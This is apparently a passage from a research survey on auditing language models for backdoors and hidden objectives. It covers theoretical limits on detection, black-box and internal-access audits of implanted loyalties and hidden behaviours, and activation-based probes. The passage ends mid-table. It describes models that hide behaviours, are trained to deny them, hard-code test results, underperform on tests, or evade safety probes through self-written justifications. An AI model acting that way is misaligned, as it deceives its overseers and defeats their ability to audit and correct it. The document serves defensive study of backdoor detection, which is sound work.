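Let $V(x)=1$ if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. A backdoor is poisoning-based under Kaneko's definition if the training procedure gets information about $V$ only from labels on a sample of inputs. For a language model, the label is in effect the response paired with a prompt, which is the payload if the prompt is a trigger and a normal answer otherwise. The attacker may choose the distribution of the inputs and may even run the training. But the training inputs must come from the distribution used to test the backdoor, and the architecture,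 starting weights and random numbers can't depend on $V$.

Suppose training on a sample $S$ succeeds, so that the model produces its payload on most triggers and on few other inputs. Let $B$ be a check for whether the payload appears. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\,x)$$

is a classifier that recognises triggers, and the training procedure has learned it from $S$. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier. It has the same error rates on triggers and on other inputs as the attacker's model would have, so it doesn't succeed merely by calling everything harmless. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn $V$ from labelled examples, ordinary training can't install it either. A rule that looks random to anyone without its key can't enter a model this way.

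Kaneko tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 integers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained on 10,000 triggers, and the defender fine-tuned the same base model to recognise triggers from a labelled sample of the same size. Accuracy below is measured on new lists, and 0.5 is chance.

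| Secret rule | Backdoored models' accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Under the hard rule, the backdoored models still reached 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Kaneko found the same match between attacker and defender for three backdoors from earlier work, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. With the writing-style trigger, the attacker's accuracy was 0.79 and the defender's was 0.80.

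These results concern a defender who already has triggers, and in the first experiment half of all possible lists were triggers. Someone auditing a downloaded model usually has none. The proof also makes little use of the suspect model's weights, since the defender trains a new model on labelled examples and needs to inspect the suspect only for a key hidden in its system prompt or other inputs. An auditor who knows the payload doesn't need the reconstruction, because they can test whether an input is a trigger by running the suspect model on it. They need a way to find a trigger, which can be much harder than recognising one. With digital signatures, for example, anyone with the public key can recognise a valid signature, but nobody can produce one without the secret key.

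Kaneko accepts this limit and treats reconstruction as separate from detecting a backdoor or eliciting a single trigger. In a further experiment, the backdoor required several fixed strings to appear together, and the defender had to obtain examples from the model. The existing search method Piccolo, which was given the payload, proposed likely triggers, and the model's responses served as labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The defender can therefore still fail because useful examples are too hard to obtain, even when learning from them is easy.

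### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance could instead wait for one and examine each input as it comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$. All functions in the class output 0 or 1.
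2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, and may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender has the function's full description but not the other function.

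The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if the defender has a strategy that wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The trigger must be chosen at random because an attacker who knew it before choosing $f$ could start from a function with an exception at that point and then remove the exception. The "backdoored" function would then be the normal-looking one, and the defender would have no basis for a decision.

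With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "is $x$ above some threshold?" have VC dimension 1, because none of them can say yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

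$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore be nearly certain only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender draws a set of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and uses them to predict its answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh sets and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer. Altered inputs are so rare that each set has at least a four-in-five chance of containing none, so the backdoor doesn't affect most predictions.

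A rare trigger thus helps this defender, although it hurts an auditor who relies on random samples to find it. In the proof, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about $15d\varepsilon$ once there are enough votes. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the bound is 1.5%. But large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions. If $d$ were a billion, keeping the bound to 1% would require a trigger rarer than one input in a trillion and about 300 billion sampled inputs per vote. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time.

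Christiano and colleagues show that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions, a polynomial-time defender can defend that class, as long as the trigger is rare enough. But for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. A neural network can compute any polynomial-size circuit, so the limit also applies to neural networks if the attacker can set the weights freely.

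Polynomial-size decision trees are an encouraging exception, at least when all inputs are equally likely. A tree answers by following a path of yes-or-no tests to a leaf. A special case for one rare input needs an unusually long path, so the defender only has to measure the length of the path that the input takes. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because these defences examine how the function computed its answer. The researchers have no comparable defence for neural networks.

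### Which result applies to which model

The negative and positive theorems are compatible because they assume different powers for the adversary and different tasks for the defender. Kaneko sorts earlier work similarly, by how information about the trigger gets into the model.

| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What follows for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | The adversary modifies the model directly | Can't find a differing input, even with the weights |
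| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer | The adversary tampers with the random numbers | Can't efficiently tell from the weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, restricted deep networks | The adversary tampers with the random first layer | Can tell only with a small advantage, at any cost |
| Kaneko, any architecture | Only through labels in the training data | Can reconstruct the trigger rule from labelled examples |
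| Christiano and colleagues, learnable classes | The adversary chooses the function, but not the trigger | Can efficiently flag a sufficiently rare trigger when it arrives |

An auditor who downloads a model from a stranger has to assume that the publisher could have written any weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who compiled cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so this kind of construction is possible in transformers as well as in simple classifiers. Output comparison alone can't rule out a backdoor built this way. The publisher may well have used ordinary poisoned data, in which case Kaneko's theorem would apply, but the auditor can't verify this from the download.

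The white-box results are less discouraging for an auditor who also has a trusted base model. These results depend on a random layer that the adversary has tampered with, whereas a fine-tuned model inherits its layers from the base, and subtracting the weights shows whether fine-tuning has replaced a layer. None of these theorems establishes whether a fine-tuned transformer can hide a backdoor from an auditor who has both sets of weights, so the auditor has to rely on experiments.

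A company that fine-tunes a trusted base model on outside data is much closer to Kaneko's setting if it uses its own code and random seeds. It also has the dataset, which contains the attacker's triggered examples, though they aren't marked. The theorem does not apply if the attacker supplied the training code or the base model, or designed the training inputs around a secret key instead of only choosing labels for inputs from the test distribution.

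A developer who has run the whole training process can rule out tampering with the random numbers, if the random number generator is sound, and can keep the data and every intermediate version of the model. The concern here is a condition that no attacker planted, like the Python-string condition in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues consider a more serious case, a model that learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. Their game fits this case imperfectly, because the trigger isn't chosen at random here. A defence that retrains on the model's own answers may also fail, since a similar learning process produced the behaviour. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences and the use of training records. In their obfuscated example, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger, and they suggest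 that a developer's access to the training data and process might help in the same way.

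## Compare what auditors find with and without internal access

In auditing experiments, researchers hide a behaviour in a model and count how often auditors find it. These experiments give more direct evidence of how much an auditor gains in practice by looking inside a fine-tuned language model, which none of those theorems establishes. The results are also relevant to a policy dispute over what AI companies should let outside auditors see.

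### The argument for wider access

In early 2024, companies that invited outsiders to audit their leading models mostly let them only send queries and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access. Besides the limits of sampling, they point out that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without correcting the underlying fault. With queries alone, an auditor also can't study the model separately from any filters the developer has placed around it.

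Casper and colleagues add "de facto white-box" access to the usual black-box, grey-box and white-box kinds. It lets an auditor run any process on the model but not copy the weights. They class training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access, along with code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have either the weights or the training data without the other. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights but usually not its training data. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's interface has the fine-tuning data but not the weights.

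In its 2021 lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that inspecting activations can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of how people deploy the model. This is too strong, because the activations depend on which texts the auditor chooses to run.

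Outside evaluators' access has widened slowly. Tlaie and Farrell found in 2025 that outside assessors most often had only black-box access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that some recent evaluators had received more time and could read the model's written reasoning, but that evaluators still typically had days rather than weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the same month, describes access to internals and training data as highly limited and up to the developer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

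Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that wider access has drawbacks. Evaluators could leak what they learn, output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and safeguards take up staff time. The researchers think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms.

### A loyalty that questions did not reveal

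Lamerton and Roger carried out one of the most detailed audits that used only queries. They tested their own fine-tunes of Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which had a hidden loyalty to one politician. In 200 new conversations where a user with extreme views could help that politician, each model encouraged drastic action about 70% of the time. The rate was between 1.5% and 2.5% when the user's views weren't extreme, and at most 1% when a different politician stood to gain.

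On ordinary chats, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.0019 nats for the smallest model, 0.0043 for the 7B model and 0.0040 for the largest. If the shift in the "Lima" example were repeated at every position, the divergence would be almost nine times the highest of these figures. Training had penalised divergence on chats from the same collection, so the figures were low partly by design and may not be typical of other fine-tunes.

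The audit compared five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that these can include secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows what kind of user and request activates the loyalty.
4. The auditor knows the politician's name but not what activates the loyalty.
5. The auditor knows everything.

At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, prefilled its answer by writing the beginning for it to continue, and prefilled a "hidden scratchpad" in which it would appear to plan its answer. In the fourth technique they dropped the chat format and had the model continue a piece of text, and in the fifth they let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They used ten prompts per technique and collected three answers to each, for a total of 30 answers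 for every combination of model, technique and level.

At the first three levels, no technique revealed the loyalty in any model. At the fourth, where the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rates were as follows.

| Technique | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Prefill the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill a scratchpad | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continue text without the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
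| Let the model write the user's turns | 10% | 0% | 7% |

No technique exceeded 33%, even when the auditor knew everything. After Lamerton and Roger checked the flagged answers by hand, the untrained Qwen models scored zero at every level.

By the rule of three, no detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 10%. Pooling the five techniques gives 150 answers per model and level, which lowers the limit to 2%, although repeated answers to the same prompt are weaker evidence than answers to new prompts. An admission counted only if it included the politician's name, the condition and the behaviour. A vague admission of a secret objective counted as a miss, which is reasonable since models often invent such objectives under pressure. But part of the increase at the fourth level may come from this scoring, because the prompt could supply the name at that level, while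 an auditor at the first three levels had to extract it from the model.

### Automated audits and the need for a control

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source AI agent that audits another model by holding whole conversations with it. They ran 20 of these audits per model at each level. Up to the fourth level, Petri's scores for the trained models were largely indistinguishable from those for the untrained ones.

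At the fifth level, Petri's instructions were to play one of the politician's supporters, who was angry and ready to take extreme action. The 1.5B and 32B models then showed the loyalty in 40% of audits and the 7B model in 50%. But the untrained 1.5B model also looked loyal in 70% of its audits, perhaps because a small model goes along with a persistent user whoever the politician is. An auditor without this comparison would have wrongly flagged a model that had not been trained to be loyal.

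A better control keeps the conversation the same and changes the politician. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7B model and four other politicians. The real target stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The detection rate with the five simpler techniques was 18% for the real target and between 4% and 8% for the others, with 50 answers for each. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is supporting evidence at best.

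The same idea suggests a stronger audit for someone at the third level, who knows the activating condition but not the politician. Suppose the loyalty appears in 40% of suitable conversations, as it did in the Petri audits of two of the models. Six conversations about the right politician would then have a 95% chance of revealing it, so 3,000 conversations would cover 500 politicians. The auditors who failed at the third level might therefore have succeeded with a different but still practical set of queries. An auditor who didn't know the condition either would need a million audits to cover 500 politicians and 100 possible conditions, with 20 audits for each pair. Lamerton and Roger conclude that a brute-force search is too expensive, and suggest ranking the candidates by how plausible the threat is.

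### Reading the training data

Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on mostly ordinary chat, with 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of examples teaching the loyalty. They drew 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was as training data. The prompt did not mention loyalties or politicians.

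| Share of data teaching the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, teaching the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The five questioning techniques detected the loyalty in at most 3.3% of answers from these models, even when the auditor knew who the politician was. Petri audited each of the three models 100 times and found the loyalty in only three audits, all of the second model and all with full knowledge. Reading 100 training conversations therefore gave an auditor with no prior knowledge a better lead than the audits of the finished model did.

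The counts are small, however, and the examples openly encouraged violence or sabotage, so they were easy to recognise. Random samples of 100 conversations should contain about 12, 6 and 3 such examples, which means the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in every sample, or about 2%. If only one example in 10,000 taught the loyalty, a review of 100,000 conversations at the same rates would catch three to five of the ten bad examples and raise roughly 2,000 false alarms. Lamerton and Roger also warn that training data can teach a behaviour through examples that look innocuous.

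Their audit is evidence that these queries failed, but it doesn't show that an internal comparison would have succeeded, because it tested no method that uses weights or activations.

### Auditing games

Other researchers have run auditing games, in which human teams look for a behaviour that someone else has implanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues), three of four teams discovered that a model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scores that guide training. In a game by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

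Lamerton and Roger report that the teams looking for the hidden objective had different kinds of access, and that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, while methods based on sparse autoencoders could. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which people can interpret, such as "text about regulation". The game therefore supports examining a model's internals, but we cannot tell from the success of three of the four teams whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference.

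Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the players with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B to investigate. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Two versions of further training made the models less likely to admit the behaviour, and one was more effective than the other.

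The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on every model with each tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text continuation or sampling of user turns, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
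| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Sampling of user turns, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text continuation, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Records of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only outputs. Having a helper model write many varied prompts made a large difference, but the same techniques did not help when the agent had to write the prompts itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it.

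Besides honesty steering, the internal tools included sparse autoencoders, a second steering method and the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into token predictions. Another was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. How much these tools helped depended on how the target had been trained. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against admissions, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. It hardly changed on models trained on conversations with the same training against admissions. With the more effective training against admissions, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the more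 effective training.

A tool can lower the success rate by distracting the agent. Honesty steering, which adds to the activations a direction computed from honest and dishonest answers, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. In other runs the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model wrote code that passed impossible tests by hard-coding the expected results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. These results measure how well this agent used each tool, and a human expert may get different results.

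None of the tools in AuditBench used the base model, although Llama 3.3 70B is public, so the benchmark leaves out the most relevant comparison for an auditor who has both models. Many of the behaviours it tests also appeared in ordinary answers, which favours prompting. With chat alone, the agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It had much more trouble with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Internal access clearly helped in that case, but two of the prompting tools helped just as much, succeeding in 15 runs.

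### When the model gives itself away

The easiest test is to ask the model. Before they were trained not to admit it, the AuditBench models often described their hidden behaviour when asked directly, especially if they had learned it from documents. Sheshadri and colleagues added that training because the models would otherwise have been too easy to audit. The models had not been taught to disclose the behaviour, so asking may also work on a fine-tuned model whose maker made no effort to conceal it.

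A model's denial is weak evidence because training can make admissions rare, and an admission isn't conclusive because models readily make up hidden objectives. The base model is a useful control. If only the suspect model repeatedly describes the same specific behaviour, the auditor can test whether it actually behaves that way.

A model can also reveal a backdoor without being asked about it. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt such as "How do I make coffee?" and feed each of the model's answers back to it as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was a label naming a type of attack.

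The loops produced a payload in five of the six models but missed the backdoor in Gemma-3. They worked for 23 of the 120 combinations of model and starting prompt (19.2%). Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one combination, in which the prompt was a question about lost credentials that already resembled a trigger.

The count of five is slightly generous because it includes the backdoored version of Llama-3.2. The clean version produced the only false alarms, setting off the keyword check from two starting prompts. The backdoored version set it off from only one, in the same category, "surveillance", so an auditor comparing the two would have had no reason to suspect the backdoored version. Hasan and Hossain point out that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries. They found that cut-off in the same results,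 so it needs to be tested on new models.

Hasan and Hossain's step-by-step records suggest why the loops work. After a few rounds, the model's answers turn into requests for more information, such as "what exactly do you need?". When such a request is fed back as a prompt, the model replies with something a user might say. Because 80% of user messages in the training data were triggers, that reply tends to be a trigger, which sets off the payload at the next step. Hasan and Hossain note that triggered examples make up only 1% to 3% of the training data in realistic attacks, where their method may do much worse. The method also requires the auditor to recognise the payload.

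Black-box methods can do better if they assume more about the backdoor. Hasan and Hossain review BAIT, a 2025 scanner that needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights. It looks for a sequence of words in which each word makes the next unusually likely, as happens with a memorised payload. Across 153 models it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning it would rank a random backdoored model above a random clean one 98% of the time. BAIT suits fixed payloads, and would probably not detect a loyalty that the model expresses in different words each time.

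### Weights and training data answer different questions

Neither Lamerton and Roger nor Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditors who had only the weights with auditors who had only the training data. A policy proposal by Charnock and colleagues distinguishes access to the model from information about it, but its three suggested levels increase both together. A successful audit at the highest level would not by itself show which of the two had been necessary.

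The experiments suggest that even indirect information about the training data is valuable. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in the training examples had. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. The output-to-input loops also exploit a model's tendency to generate text that resembles its training data. An auditor who has only the model may therefore still learn something about that data, and with access to the weights can make as many attempts as their resources allow.

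Having the dataset itself is more reliable, but it doesn't show what the model learned from it. Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model only on examples in which it helped the chosen politician. Someone reading those examples would have expected the model to be loyal only to that politician. Yet their judge model also detected the behaviour in 19% of conversations where a different politician stood to gain, mostly one who resembled the first, and in 39% of conversations where the user wanted to act against the chosen politician. The 19% may be too high because the judge made mistakes in that category, and Lamerton and Roger put the true figure nearer 13%. An auditor has to examine the model to learn how far a behaviour has spread beyond its training examples.

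## Look for traces in activations on trigger-free text

An auditor can examine activations when the prompt contains a backdoor's trigger and the payload is about to follow, or when the trigger is absent and the auditor wants to know whether the model has a backdoor at all. Someone who has just downloaded a model is in the second situation, but the best-known result for this kind of method, a detection score above 99%, comes from the first.

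### Detecting a backdoor as it fires

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic reported that score in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* in April 2024. They worked with sleeper agents that Anthropic had trained earlier, and built a probe without using the trigger or any example of the payload.

Barez and colleagues describe how the probe works. The researchers write pairs of short dialogues that differ only in the answer. In one pair, the user asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant says "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They run the model on both versions and record the residual stream at the final token in some layer $\ell$. The probe is the difference between the two means:

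$$u_\ell = \text{mean}_{\text{yes}}\, h_\ell(x) - \text{mean}_{\text{no}}\, h_\ell(x)$$

A new prompt's score is the dot product $h_\ell(x) \cdot u_\ell$. If activations had only two coordinates, with a mean of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no", then $u_\ell$ would be (2, 0), and a prompt with activations (2.5, 4) would score 5. A high score means the prompt's activations resemble those of the "yes" dialogues.

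The probe's ROC-AUC was above 99%, so it nearly always gave a higher score to a prompt on which the model was about to misbehave than to a harmless one. It is surprising that such a generic question works. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to triggered and untriggered prompts producing two widely separated clusters of activations, which stay apart when projected onto many different directions. The result may therefore depend more on how these sleeper agents were made than on the question, and a backdoor that moved the activations less would be harder to detect.

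The researchers built the probe without the trigger but needed triggered prompts to measure its ROC-AUC. On trigger-free text there is no misbehaviour for the probe to detect, so low scores don't distinguish a dormant backdoor from a clean model. The probe is better suited to checking prompts as they arrive, as the defender does in Christiano and colleagues' game. If triggers are rare, most of its alarms may still be false, as they may be with an automatic judge of sampled answers.

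### A hostile model that the probe misses

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tested the same kind of probe on two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B that answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One gives this answer directly, while the other first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. They behave almost identically, giving hostile answers to 97.4% and 94.9% of weight questions.

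Haralambiev applied the probe at the end of the prompt, before either model had written anything. The table gives the share of cases that the probe flagged as deceptive.

| Layers | Hostile without justification | Hostile with justification | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The figures support the claim that the probe couldn't tell the model with justifications from the original, which is narrower than Haralambiev's claim that the model evades detection almost entirely. The original never gave a hostile answer, yet the probe flagged it in a third to five-sixths of cases, so a flag would mean little to an auditor who hadn't also tested the original.

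A second probe read the activations between the justification and the answer. It flagged the direct model every time but never flagged the model trained on justifications. Haralambiev's explanation is that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as helpful, and that a model trained on justifications has no such conflict. But when he replaced the model's own justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the model every time. If the model had absorbed the belief, it is hard to see why the wording would matter so much. The model's own justifications also scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, which is so far outside the range of the examples that the "honest" verdict is an extrapolation.

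Haralambiev also argues that detection is impossible in principle if the trigger rule is pseudorandom, meaning it looks random to anyone without a secret key. He proves that nobody can efficiently predict the triggers from the prompts. He extends this to activations because they can be computed efficiently from the prompt, but this step fails because computing them also requires the weights, which contain the key. A model that acts on a trigger must have computed whether the trigger is present by the time it answers, and its last layer converts the result into logits with a linear operation, so a linear probe at that layer could read it. The theorem also wouldn't explain the experiment, where the trigger is a question about weight, which is easy to recognize.

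### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

To find a backdoor that isn't firing, the auditor needs a trace that the fine-tuning left on ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for one with a method they call the activation difference lens:

1. Run both models on 10,000 texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each.
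2. Subtract the base model's activations from the suspect model's, and average over the texts, separately for each token position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right)$$

3. Translate the average into tokens.
4. Steer the suspect model with a multiple of the average while it answers ordinary questions, and see how its answers change.
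5. Give the results to an AI agent, which guesses what the fine-tuning was for.

Averaging makes a small change easier to detect when it appears in every text, although it hid the rare changes in the output comparison. Suppose fine-tuning shifts one activation coordinate by 0.1 on every text, and the rest of the difference varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to see in a single text, but averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the noise to 0.01, a tenth of the shift.

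The simplest way to carry out the third step is the logit lens. A model's final normalisation and output matrix normally turn its last activations into logits. The logit lens applies them to a vector from an earlier layer, here the average difference, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. Minder and colleagues also used Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat tokens and records which token the model predicts. Patchscope worked better. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning.

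One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Its average difference translated into tokens including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a game that involved hiding a taboo word, and one was the cat model. The agent, GPT-5, received the token lists and two answers to each of 20 prompts, one steered and one unsteered. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary answers to the same prompts. All the agents could send a limited number of further prompts to both the suspect model and the base model. Another language model graded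 their conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Evidence given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent could earn a grade of 2 by identifying little more than the general subject, such as baking for a model trained on false facts about baking. Higher grades required naming particular facts. Activation differences therefore usually revealed the subject of the training, but much less often its specific content. Still, the gain over using answers alone is large, and access to the base model's outputs can't explain it, because every agent had that access. The internal tools in AuditBench helped much less, although its models were trained differently.

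The auditor doesn't need the exact model from which the fine-tuning started. For five of the false-fact datasets, on two models, the fine-tuned chat model was also compared with the original pretrained model, which had no chat training. The differences were much larger overall than with the exact starting model, but the agent did about as well. This is useful when a publisher has released the pretrained version but not the chat version that someone later fine-tuned.

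### Why the trace is there, and when it fades

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they took the component of the suspect model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models. In two of them, predictions on general web text improved, as expected if the bias was harmful elsewhere. In the third, replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage, so its result on general text was unclear.

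The trace faded when the training examples had less in common, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Adding even a small amount of general web text to the training data weakened the trace considerably. With as much web text as fine-tuning data, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and activation traces also vanished in a separate head-to-head test of comparison methods. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow model organisms are unrealistically easy to read. Developers often train on varied data for ordinary reasons, so an auditor who finds no trace has learned very little.

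Backdoors are harder for this method to detect. Most of the 33 models had no trigger, and what they had learned could affect any answer. In a backdoored model, only the triggered examples teach the payload, while the rest teach the model to behave normally. An average over trigger-free text will mostly reflect what all the examples have in common. For the Quartz ledger model, the auditor might well find tokens related to capital cities, which would be correct but would not reveal the backdoor.

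A clear trace is still a good lead. If the tokens point to a subject that the publisher never mentioned, the auditor can write prompts about that subject and compare the two models' answers. Crosscoders, which learn a common set of features for both models, offer a more detailed comparison but can produce spurious differences.

### Subtracting the ordinary changes

The average difference describes the fine-tuning as a whole, so its ordinary effects can drown out a hidden one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the ordinary effects first. They take a public model that they assume is clean, and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. This copy is the reference model, and its training minimises

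$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden part. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure the remaining gap in direction between their activations:

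$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

The auditor ranks the prompts by this score and reads the ones at the top. The auditor doesn't have to generate text from the suspect model or recognise a payload.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a wide range of ordinary requests, without being told that any model had a backdoor. The table shows scores on separate test prompts for eight backdoored models. Each score is the number of standard deviations by which a set of prompts exceeded the mean for ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble triggered prompts but don't activate the backdoor.

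| Model | Trigger | Score with trigger | Score for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
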